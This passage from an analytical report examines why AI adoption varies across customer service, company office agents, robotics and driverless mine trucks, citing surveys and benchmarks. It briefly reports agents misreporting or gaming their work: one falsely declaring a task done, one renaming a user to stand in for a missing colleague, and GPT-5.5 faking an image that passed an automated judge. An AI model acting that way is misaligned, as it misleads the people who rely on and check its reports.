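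- When software noticed that a request was beyond the agent's ability, the chat took 19% longer than one that a person had handled throughout, but quality did not suffer.
- When the software noticed only that the customer was frustrated, the chat took 41% longer. Repeat contacts rose by six percentage points and ratings fell by 0.93.
- When the worker stepped in without waiting for a warning, ratings fell by 0.52 and repeat contacts, if anything, declined.

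A containment target encourages late handovers, which were the most damaging kind in this experiment. Containment also doesn't measure a benefit found in the experiment, where workers who supervised the AI agent got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled themselves, probably because they could give those chats more attention.

Both experiments took place in 2024, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiments are a poor guide to how many chats an AI agent could finish today. Their evidence that the measures give different results is less likely to go out of date.

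### Klarna

In February 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first four weeks. That was two-thirds of the company's total, and Klarna compared it to the work of 700 full-time employees.

The comparison is plausible as a measure of volume. It implies about 160 chats per employee per working day, and a Taobao worker handling three chats at a time could get through nearly 200. But the assistant did not necessarily solve the customer's problem in every chat it handled.

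A year later Siemiatkowski wrote that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans" and promised that Klarna would become the best at offering customers a person to talk to. According to a Bloomberg report that DesignRush cites, he said the company's focus on cost had harmed quality, and Klarna then hired customer service staff again. ITPro's *‘Digital first, but not digital only’* reports that in mid-2025 he described a future in which customers would pay extra to deal with a person and everyone else would get an automated agent.

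These statements don't show that AI customer service failed, though people often cite Klarna as proof that it did. Klarna never said it had switched the assistant off, and the assistant could still be answering most chats even though the company hired some people back. The case does show that a company can publish impressive numbers for a year before concluding that quality has suffered.

### What companies do with their staff

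Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service managers in the autumn of 2025. Only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, and most said they were serving more customers with steady staff numbers. In a later report on the same survey, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by March 2027, and that 85% were giving their workers extra tasks.

That report also says that 63% were reducing staff by not replacing people who leave. This is hard to reconcile with the 20%, unless many managers were describing plans or didn't attribute the reductions to AI. The 20% may therefore understate AI's effect on jobs. The survey relied on managers' own accounts and didn't measure how many problems AI solved.

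Gartner predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. It also expects that by 2028, new rules guaranteeing access to a person will increase the number of requests people handle by 30%. Neither date has passed. Gartner sells advice to the managers it surveys, and a forecast that cutting staff will go wrong gives them a reason to buy it.

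### Whether customers simply dislike machines

Customers may dislike dealing with a machine however well it works, in which case better AI would not help much. The strongest evidence comes from chats that Taobao's AI agent finished alone. These were 65% shorter than comparable chats with a person, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Yet ratings were 0.86 points lower, on a scale where the average was 3.57. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the agent and the workers communicated, not to how well they solved problems.

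Other evidence suggests that customers mind AI service less when a person is involved or available. When Taobao's workers sent or adapted AI-written suggestions, ratings rose slightly, so customers did not mind the AI's words when a person had chosen them. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026. Half said that AI made dealing with companies easier, and 87% said that companies using it must also let customers reach a person. Customers who were unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

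Customers in the survey were also about three times more likely to have used a general tool such as ChatGPT for their latest problem than the company's own chatbot, which suggests that they don't dislike machines in general. They may distrust a company's chatbot because it represents the company, or because they remember older ones that could only recite answers. More capable AI would not remove the first reason.

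### Fast progress on routine requests

The evidence that AI progress in customer service has lagged is weaker than it was in 2024. The best retail score on τ-bench rose by 28 percentage points in a little over two years, and the best airline score rose by 52, though fixes to the test account for some of that. Models now solve nearly all the phone company tasks that τ²-bench introduced in 2025. On standard requests, AI's skill at customer service has not clearly fallen behind its skill at programming.

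Deployment is harder to judge, because companies mostly publish how many conversations AI handled rather than how many problems it solved. Progress looks slower on phone calls and on requests that require combining many rules, as in the banking test. The evidence for an economic return is mixed. AI-assisted workers resolve more problems per hour, and managers report serving more customers with the same staff, but companies can't calculate the cost per solved problem unless they can count solved problems.

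Routine requests are also the easiest for a company to check. A program can look up whether a refund went out or an address changed, much as τ-bench compares databases. A database doesn't show whether a customer with a complicated complaint got a fair answer. This pattern fits the practice explanation, but routine requests are also simpler, so it isn't yet clear whether AI does better on them for that reason or because they are easy to check.

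## Company AI agents: missing context, permissions and checking

A customer service agent handles the same few kinds of request thousands of times, while other office work varies more. In one day, a clerk may match invoices to orders, chase a missing signature and prepare figures for a meeting. An AI agent can attempt such work about as cheaply as it can attempt programming, so any lag behind programming must have other causes.

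### What companies deployed and what it returned

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the consulting firm McKinsey's annual AI survey of companies, which 1,719 people in 97 countries answered in May and June. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling AI agents in at least one department, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%.

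Agent deployment is still limited within each department. In IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management (organising and finding a company's documents), 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

The economic return did not grow with deployment. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their company's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The share who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant also held at about 6%. These figures cover every use of AI, including chatbots, so they don't isolate what agents contributed. They are estimates by individual employees, few of whom could work out how much of their company's profit came from AI. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive.

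In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) covers a narrower group of 501 managers and executives in the United States, all at companies that were at least testing agents. About 42% had tested or deployed them, and 43% had deployed them in more than one department. The remaining 15% had scaled up several agents working together across departments, often on tasks with low risk and low returns. That 15% is a share of companies already interested in agents, but it also measures scaling across departments, while McKinsey asked about scaling in a single department.

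When Deloitte asked what stood in the way, 72% of respondents said they lacked unified, accessible data, 70% didn't feel able to trust and govern agents, and 67% found it too costly and complex to connect agents to their other systems. The data and connection problems lie in a company's own systems, while trust depends on both the company's controls and how often the agent makes mistakes. McKinsey and Deloitte both sell advice on reorganising companies, so they have an interest in finding that companies need to reorganise.

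Companies clearly want AI agents. In a separate Deloitte survey, 74% planned to deploy them within two years, and 23% already used them at least moderately, according to Accounting Today's *Many expect to use AI agents*.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

In July 2025, Challapally and colleagues wrote in *The GenAI Divide*, published with the Project NANDA group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the best-known figure on the subject, and many people have since repeated it as "95% of AI pilots fail".

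The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences. Conference attendees who agree to answer questions are not a random sample of managers, and 52 organisations are too few for a precise percentage for the whole economy.

Their definition of success matters more. They counted a specialised AI tool as successful if its users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. About 60% of the organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, a quarter succeeded, which is a poor result but much better than 5%.

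By the same measure, general chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better. About half of the organisations had tried one, and 40% counted it as a success.

Critics have objected to the small sample and the reliance on what executives said in interviews. Gains too scattered for a manager to notice and pilots that were still running would both count as zero. Critics also point out that Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and that the report recommended agents with better memory as the remedy. The interviews took place in the first half of 2025, so they describe older models than companies use now. The McKinsey figure of 37% is better evidence on returns because the sample is larger and the question is the same each year, although it too relies on what people say about their own employers.

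### One invoice dispute

An invented example shows why an agent can do well in tests and still be of little use to a company. A food manufacturer orders 1,000 boxes from a supplier at a contract price of $11 each. The supplier sends an invoice for $12,400, and the manufacturer's AI agent has to work out how much to pay.

Two things have happened since the companies signed the contract. The manufacturer's buyer agreed by email to pay $12.40 a box until cardboard became cheaper. Then 40 boxes arrived wet, and the warehouse supervisor wrote on the delivery note that the supplier would not charge for them. The correct payment is 960 × $12.40, or $11,904. An agent that doesn't have all the records gets a different answer:

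| Records available to the agent | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1,000 × $11 | $11,000 |
| Contract and delivery note | 960 × $11 | $10,560 |
| Contract and email | 1,000 × $12.40 | $12,400 |
| All three | 960 × $12.40 | $11,904 |

The agent does its arithmetic correctly every time. A more capable model would make the same mistakes unless it recognized that a record might be missing and could identify the right person to ask. Some facts may not be in any record. For example, everyone in the office may know that the finance director wants this supplier paid quickly because nobody else makes boxes of the right size, but nobody has written it down.

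The next difficulty is access. The email is in the buyer's mailbox, next to messages about salaries and job applicants, and the contract is in a system that belongs to the legal department. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may read them. If it may also make payments, a fraudster could email it a false bank account number. Read-only access avoids that risk, but then an employee still has to make the payment. A software supplier can't remove these decisions by spending more, because each customer makes them for itself.

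Even if an agent can see every record, the company may not have defined a correct result. Its files show what it paid in earlier disputes, but not whether it should have paid that much. A supplier that doesn't complain may have been paid the right amount or too much. An agent trained to imitate past payments would copy old mistakes, and one trained to avoid complaints would learn to overpay.

The company could build a verifier. Suppose it pays an accountant $60 an hour to work out the right payment in 200 old disputes, spending an hour on each. For $12,000, the company can then measure the success rate of an agent that is right about 90% of the time to within roughly four percentage points. In the earlier classification, this is an input for sale. But another company has different contracts and unwritten rules, so it would have to pay for its own answer key, whereas a coding test for a widely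 used program is useful to every AI developer.

### How errors multiply

Settling the dispute may take the agent dozens of steps, such as opening a system, searching it, reading a document and comparing two numbers. If each step succeeds with probability s, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is sⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. Raising that chance to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.9% on each step, which means making about a tenth as many mistakes.

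A company can reduce the number of steps an agent must get right in a row by having a person check the work along the way. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, ten in a row succeed about 90% of the time. If the checker always notices mistakes and sends the agent back to the last check, a 50-step task with a single check at the end takes about 83 steps on average, because the agent repeats all 50 whenever one fails. Checking after every ten steps reduces the average to about 55.

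Checks take time, and they can use up the whole gain. Suppose a clerk needs 45 minutes to settle a dispute alone. With the agent, the clerk checks its answer and does the whole job again if it is wrong:

| Agent's success rate | Time to check an answer | Clerk's average time per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| 61% | 15 minutes | About 33 minutes |
| 61% | 30 minutes | About 48 minutes |

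In the last row, the agent is right most of the time but still makes the clerk slower, so a company would correctly report no return from it. Faster checking can therefore help the company as much as a better model.

The formula underestimates P when an agent corrects its own mistakes. If it corrects half of them, s rises from 99% to 99.5% and P over 50 steps rises to 78%. Mistakes are also not independent, since an agent that misunderstands the task will get many steps wrong. An agent's pass^k in customer service tests can exceed the formula's prediction because its failures there are not independent either.

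### Few steps and human checks

Companies whose agents are already at work keep the chains of steps short. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents, analysed 86 systems that were in use or in a pilot with real users, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five.

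Most of these agents don't plan their own work. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers had laid out the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent helps medical staff get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change their order or add new ones.

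The teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. Some agents could read records but not change them. Others worked in a copy of the system, and their changes reached the real one only after passing automatic checks. One company gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, which is a good answer to the question of the buyer's mailbox. Just over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before they affect customers.

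Companies rely mostly on people to check their agents. Of 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% used human review and 52% used a second language model as a judge, often together with human review. With so few answers, the true share using human review could plausibly be between 60% and 90%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback and comparing versions in live use.

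Pan and colleagues name coding as a rare exception, because its results are quick to check. Feedback on the insurance agent comes much later, through financial losses or delayed approvals. Only one of the 20 teams used a model trained by reinforcement learning, and that was for scientific discovery. Others avoided further training partly because they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. So most companies took a general model and wrote instructions for it, without using practice to improve their agents.

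The most common reason for building an agent was to raise productivity, which 80% mentioned. Only 12% mentioned reducing risk, whose benefits take longer to measure. Companies may be choosing tasks partly by how easily they can see a result. Asked about their biggest challenge in development, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

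This evidence describes systems that survived long enough for someone to answer questions about them, and many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. It shows how working agents were built in 2025, not how many projects failed. The short chains of steps also don't prove that agents would fail on longer ones, because a cautious company would limit a good agent too. The teams did say they deliberately gave up capability to keep control.

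### TheAgentCompany and the Remote Labor Index

Two tests measure agents' skill at office work more directly. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own websites for code, files, project plans and chat. Language models play the employees, whom the agent can ask for information. The 175 tasks include writing code, filling in spreadsheets and preparing personnel documents. Programs check the results against a list of milestones, using a language model to judge less structured output.

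The best model in the published results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, completed 30.3% of the tasks, averaging 27 steps and more than $4 per task. Models did better on software tasks than on administration, finance or data science, although people usually need more training to write software. Xu and colleagues suspect two causes. Prominent tests measured coding, so developers concentrated on it, and public code is abundant while administrative and financial records stay inside companies.

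Some failures did not look like a lack of technical ability. One agent asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person. Another couldn't find the colleague it needed to question, so it renamed a different user to that colleague's name. Agents also got stuck on a pop-up window that they only had to close.

Building the tasks and their checks took about 3,000 hours, or 17 per task. If an hour costs $50, that is about $860 a task, within the price range that Barber and Denain reported for ready-made practice tasks. So checkable office tasks are not unusually expensive to make, at least for an invented company whose data can be used without permission.

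The other test, from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, videos, floor plans and data analyses. Half paid $200 or less, and the average project took a person 29 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and all the files. Human graders compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

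At its launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six of them. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 46% of the failures involved poor quality and 36% incomplete work, and some projects had more than one fault. The score has since risen very fast:

| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
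| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the test's public ranking. The next best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra, were far behind at 21.3% and 20.8%. Scale Labs, which runs the grading, lists the same scores for those two.

Part of the rise comes from better conditions for the agents. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The Center, a research organisation that helped to create the test, also gave each agent up to 24 hours, professional software and a second agent to criticise its drafts. A company could do the same, so the gains are real, but the model alone didn't produce them. The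 $150 limit is not far below the price of a typical project.

The projects still need human graders. The Center built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its grades matched people's on older models. On newer models it passed too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, almost three times the 6.3% that people passed. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a grader noticed only by opening the 3D model. A company that relied on such a judge would greatly overestimate how often its agent's work was acceptable.

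The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months on work that is hard to check. This counts against a strict version of the practice explanation, in which agents can improve only where an automatic verifier exists. Some of the skill may have carried over from tasks that are easy to check, such as coding.

The results also cast doubt on the simple formula for multiplied errors. In July the agents' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, even though longer projects might involve more steps and so more chances to fail. Human hours are a poor measure of an agent's steps, since an agent can produce in minutes a drawing that takes a person a day. The formula is still a reason to be wary of tasks with many steps, but it does not reliably predict how agents will do on jobs that take people a long time.

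Neither test covers the whole invoice dispute. In the Remote Labor Index, the client has already gathered the files and described the result they want, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to people. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI that improves on tests like this one to become more useful in practice. But they conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

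Agents showed a similar level of skill on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer test of professional tasks with checkable outcomes, and this result does not depend on one exceptional model. The best agent passed 45.9% of the 122 public tasks, and the next five passed between 41% and 43.4%.

### Slow returns as a stage of reorganisation

The agents' skill may not be the main reason for the flat profits. Companies usually have to reorganise before a general-purpose technology pays off, meaning one that is useful in most industries, such as electricity or computers. The economic historian Paul David described how American factories at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came decades later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the building around the flow of work.

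Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modelled this idea mathematically in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Reorganising takes work, but official statistics mostly don't count a better way of working as something a company has produced. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in a J shape.

Suppose a company turns 100 hours of work a year into 100 units of output. For two years it spends 10 of those hours redesigning how it handles invoices, so its output falls to 90 units a year and its measured productivity drops by 10%. In the third year, all 100 hours go into normal work again and the new process yields 115 units. Anyone who looked only at the first two years would conclude that the technology had failed. Looking only at the third year would overstate the gain, because the 115 units also depend on the 20 hours spent on the redesign, which nobody counts as investment.

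Both surveys partly support this account. In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the companies with the highest returns had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Most leaders Deloitte interviewed said they were adding agents on top of existing processes. According to CIO Dive, respondents to the Deloitte survey expected most organisations to take at least three or four more years to rebuild half of their processes around agents. Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey thinks the limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change.

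The comparison of high and low returns is weak evidence that redesigning work raises returns, though. It rests on 92 respondents, and a company that already earns a lot from AI has more reason and more money to redesign its work.

A deeper objection is that new employees join badly organised companies every day and learn to do the job anyway. They ask colleagues where the contract is, notice that a price looks odd and remember the answer for next time. If an agent could do this, the manufacturer would not have to reorganise its records before using one. The need to reorganise is then partly a result of what agents can't yet do, so the two accounts overlap. Supporters of the J-curve can reply that redesigning the work may be cheaper than waiting for an agent that can cope however disorganised the company is.

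### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The accounts lead to different predictions:

| Observation | If agents lack skill | If companies are still reorganising |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets all the records, the access and a clear goal for a company's old cases | It still fails often | It does about as well as employees |
| A company changes to a better model but keeps its processes | Returns rise soon | Returns hardly change |
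| A company redesigns a process but keeps the same model | Returns hardly change | Returns rise after a delay |
| A new company builds its work around agents from the start | It does little better than older ones | It does clearly better |

The Remote Labor Index comes close to the test in the first row, but it uses freelance projects instead of a company's own cases. In October 2025, agents failed 97.5% of the time even with every file and a clear brief. Lack of skill was then enough to explain poor returns on this kind of work, however well a company was organised. The best agent now fails about 59% of the time, so lack of skill explains less of the poor returns than it did.

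McKinsey's respondents answered in May and June 2026, when few companies could have used the best current models for long, so their flat profits can't show whether more capable models would raise returns. Coding is some evidence that the need to reorganise isn't the only cause of flat profits. Companies have had to reorganise for AI coding too, yet the software company described earlier was using AI for most of its code within a year. But programmers already had shared records and automatic tests, so they may have had less to reorganise.

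The J-curve account also needs a date by which profits should rise. Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, and if companies may take just as long with agents, no result in the next few years could count against it. A fair test would check whether companies already scaling agents in 2025 report higher profits by 2028 than similar companies that waited. McKinsey may be able to run this test, since 552 of its survey respondents answered in both 2025 and 2026.

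## Telling the constraints apart

Expensive trials, scarce data and results that are hard to check often occur together, and if a field has two of these problems, studying that field alone won't reveal which one is holding it back. This table compares the four fields with programming. The entries are rough judgements.

| Field | Cost of a trial | Training data | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
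| Programming | Low: a computer resets the project and runs many copies at once | Plentiful: public code | Mostly easy: tests run in seconds, though they miss poor quality |
| Self-driving cars | High: failures are so rare that a test takes millions of miles | Plentiful for ordinary driving, scarce for dangerous moments | Easy for one crash, slow for a whole safety record |
| General-purpose robots | High: each attempt takes a robot, time and someone to reset the scene | Scarce: people have to record it | Easy for single acts, such as placing a cup |
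| Customer service | Low: a practice conversation costs less than a dollar | Plentiful: companies store their chats | Easy for refunds, hard for complaints |
| Company AI agents | Low in a copy of the company's systems | Scarce: records are private, and some rules are unwritten | Hard: few companies have an answer key |

No single constraint separates the fast fields from the slow ones. Easy checking isn't enough, because robots have been slow to learn tasks like putting a cup on a shelf, even though anyone can see whether they have succeeded. In customer service, records are ample and attempts are easy to repeat, but the records seldom include whether the customer got a good outcome, so a developer can't simply train on the successes.

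Whole fields also differ in age, funding and danger. Comparing two kinds of work inside one field removes some of these differences. The next table compares what happened in four such pairs with what we would expect if one constraint explained everything.

| Pair | If only trial cost mattered | If only data mattered | If only checking mattered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots: running and handling objects | No gap: simulators make both kinds of attempt cheap | Handling ahead: it has far more recordings | No gap: a fall and a dropped cup are both easy to see | Running far ahead |
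| Vehicles: mine trucks and city cars | Mines ahead: a test takes fewer miles | Cities ahead: anyone can record city driving | No gap: a collision is obvious in both | Mines ahead by 12 years |
| Customer service: password resets and disputed charges | No gap: both are one chat | No gap: companies store both | Resets ahead | Resets probably ahead |
| Company agents: software and other office work | No gap: both happen on computers | Software ahead: much code is public | Software ahead | Software ahead in skill, less clearly in deployment |

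The spending explanation predicts no gap in any pair whose two halves received similar funding.

### Running and handling objects

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) taught a real four-legged robot to walk by trial and error. They chose a method that needs few attempts because too many can damage the robot.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot in a simulator that ran thousands of copies of it at once on one graphics chip. The robot learned to cross flat ground in under four minutes of training, and stairs, slopes and obstacles in 20 minutes. Earlier systems for rough ground had needed 12 to 120 hours. A run of 1,500 training updates covered at least 17 days of simulated walking, and the trained controller then worked on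 a real robot.

It worked because of domain randomisation, in which the simulator gives each robot a different ground friction, adds errors to its sensor readings and shoves it every ten seconds. A robot that copes with all these variations can usually cope with the real world, because real conditions are roughly one more variation.

Two-legged robots followed. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoids on one graphics chip and then ran the trained controllers on two commercial robot models. In *Push the Limit* (2026), a full-size humanoid ran 100 metres in 14 seconds after about 15 hours of training on eight chips. Its training used only 268 seconds of recorded human motion, which showed people standing, turning, walking and running.

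In August 2026 a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra won a 100-metre final in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds. The winning time over 400 metres fell from 88 seconds to 38 in a year. Another robot from the same company won a 400-metre race with its hands held in front of its face. Its engineers explain in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that they had designed a human arm swing, but in simulation the robot settled on a posture that puts less load on its shoulder joints.

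Factory work did not speed up in the same way. That month Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that its robots in car factories could do only simple assembly, worked less efficiently than people and needed retraining for every new task, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026).

Attempts at handling objects also take little time and computing, so that can't be the whole difference between handling and running. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a review of 113 methods for teaching robot hands, reports that one graphics chip can now repeat in under an hour an experiment in turning a cube in a robot's fingers that once took OpenAI 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips. There are also far more recordings of handling than of running, including 100,000 hours from Xiaomi's hand-held grippers. So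 the simple versions of all three explanations fail to account for the difference between running and handling.

The trial-cost explanation is better if it counts only informative trials. Robots can learn from simulated falls because they closely resemble real ones, but simulated grasps may not be realistic enough, for the reasons Goldberg gives. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) adds that most simulators treat objects as rigid because simulating soft materials and changing friction would take too much computing.

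Several experiments show how far simulated practice in handling now carries over:

- Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025), in *VIRAL*, trained a humanoid entirely in simulation to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. It succeeded in 54 of 59 real attempts. An expert steering the robot by remote control always succeeded, and a beginner succeeded 73% of the time.
- *DexSim2Real* (2026) used feedback from a general AI model to adjust the simulator. Over six handling tasks, success rates in simulation and reality differed by 8.3 percentage points on average, compared with 28.5 for ordinary domain randomisation.
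- *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained one model on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, for tasks that combine walking and handling. The first completed 43.3% of real attempts and the second 46.7%. By the formula used earlier for robots, it would take more than 3,000 attempts each to tell these rates apart, so the two kinds of data may be equally good here.

These results are much better than they would be if simulation didn't work for hands, but they are not yet good enough for a factory. Xue and colleagues' robot took 20.2 seconds a cycle and failed about once in 12 cycles, so it would need help about every four minutes.

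Researchers disagree about the cause of the remaining gap. Abuelsamen found that most people who blame contact physics have not measured its effect. When someone did trace a failure, the cause was usually the robot's cameras or motors. In one study that did measure a modelling error, the robot grasped the object in eight of ten attempts when the simulated physics best matched reality, and in none of ten when the match was worst. If Abuelsamen is right, better sensors and motors, which companies can buy, would help more than better simulated friction.

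Xue and colleagues blame the labour of building simulations. Engineers can simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic, but each task takes its own tuning, and household work involves thousands of them, whereas running needs only one simulation. They write that a few days of good remote-control recordings can often beat months of simulation work. Researchers seem to agree, since Abuelsamen counts 22 of the 34 methods published in 2025 as learning from human demonstrations, while in 2023 methods trained in simulation outnumbered those trained on demonstrations 13 to 4. The effort counted for a simulated trial should therefore include building a simulation that makes the trial informative.

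This pair has other differences that make it hard to interpret:

- **Scoring attempts.** Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten reward terms for walking and used nearly the same ones for different robots. Xue and colleagues had to write separate rewards for walking, placing, grasping and turning, for a single task. Seeing that a cup is on a shelf is easy, but scoring a half-finished grasp is not.
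- **Hardware.** The humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026 had 95-centimetre legs and liquid cooling, according to instrumentation.co.za's *Humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026). Only about 40% of the robots in that race ran fully autonomously.
- **What the result measures.** A race record is one excellent attempt at one task. Factories want reliability on many tasks. The robot that ran the 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, a day before the final, hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist, as ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) describes. Rodney Brooks, whose doubts about robot hands came up earlier, objects that the half-marathon course was "all pre-mapped", according to SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon*.

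Learned walking is not fully solved either. The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes robots trained this way as often brittle in conditions their training did not cover.

### Mine trucks and city cars

The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling a driverless system for mine trucks in 2008, a year before Google started work on self-driving cars and 12 years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. By April 2026 it had put its 1,000th driverless truck to work, and customers had used the system to move 11.5 billion tonnes of material, according to Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026).

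Newer suppliers have grown faster. CiDi, a Chinese company, had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*. EACON claims more than 2,500 in *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026). The three companies together account for about 5,400 trucks, compared with at least 3,800 Waymo cars in September. The truck figures come from the suppliers themselves, and some of the trucks they shipped may not be working yet.

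Mines are easier for self-driving trucks because the owner controls the roads. The owner decides who may enter, trains everyone who does, and can move a road if the trucks struggle with it, so most of the rare situations found on public roads never arise. A truck that hits an earth bank also damages only itself, so a mine may accept a failure rate that a city wouldn't.

Suppose a mine would accept one such collision per 100,000 miles. By the 3N rule, its trucks would have to drive about 300,000 miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that they do better. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, 78 converted trucks have driven more than 12.1 million kilometres while moving 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*. They moved the latest 100 million tonnes in five months. If the distance per tonne stayed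 the same, the fleet drives about 300,000 miles a month, enough to complete the test in one month. Waymo's cars needed about 271 million miles to approach the distance required to rule out a human-level death rate.

The amount of driving data is a poor explanation for why driverless haulage became a business much earlier than driverless taxis. EACON's trucks have driven 120 million kilometres (about 75 million miles), a little over a quarter of Waymo's driverless distance. Data can still matter if we measure it against the variety of situations a vehicle meets, because a million miles on the same few haul roads cover nearly everything that happens there.

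This pair is badly confounded, however. A mining company doesn't need a city's permission to run trucks on its own land. It also already pays drivers to run large trucks on repeated routes, so it can easily work out what automation would save. Waymo has raised about $27 billion, and the mining suppliers seem likely to have spent far less, though their announcements don't include a figure. If so, they made more progress with less money, which is hard to explain by spending alone. But they were also solving an easier problem, so lower spending is not evidence of a constraint.

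Driverless trucks were also slow to spread in mines at first. Komatsu took 18 years to reach 1,000 trucks, and Roy Hill's first 100 million tonnes took more than three years. In Western Australia, EACON tested its system at one operation before removing the safety drivers at another, where it started with six trucks on the day shift. Some of the delay in city driving may therefore be the time it normally takes to introduce a dangerous machine.

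### Password resets and disputed charges

When one customer forgets a password and another disputes an $80 charge, the company they contact can store both chats and simulate both cheaply. Within minutes, it can see whether the first customer has logged in. For the second, its records show only whether it refunded the money, not whether it should have. That depends on what the customer agreed to, what the shop can prove and how the company reads its own rules.

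Checking differs most in this pair, so it looks like good evidence for the practice explanation. Taobao's experiment fits, since the company let its AI agent handle only standardised requests. But routine requests are also simpler, as noted earlier. Separating the two causes takes requests that are complicated but checkable, and requests that are simple but hard to check:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
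|---|---|---|
| Simple | Resetting a password | Telling a customer tactfully that a parcel is lost |
| Complicated | Restoring a phone's connection with the customer's help | Deciding a disputed charge |

AI should do well on both requests in the left-hand column if checking matters most, and on both in the top row if complexity matters most.

The tests described earlier give some evidence for each constraint. The best models now solve nearly all the phone company's tasks in τ²-bench, which are complicated but have a clear result. This favours checking as the constraint. The imaginary bank's tasks in τ-Knowledge also have a clear result, but in May the best model still failed most of them, which favours complexity. However, the bank test was only two months old then, while τ²-bench had been public for more than a year, so developers may have had less time to work on the bank's tasks.

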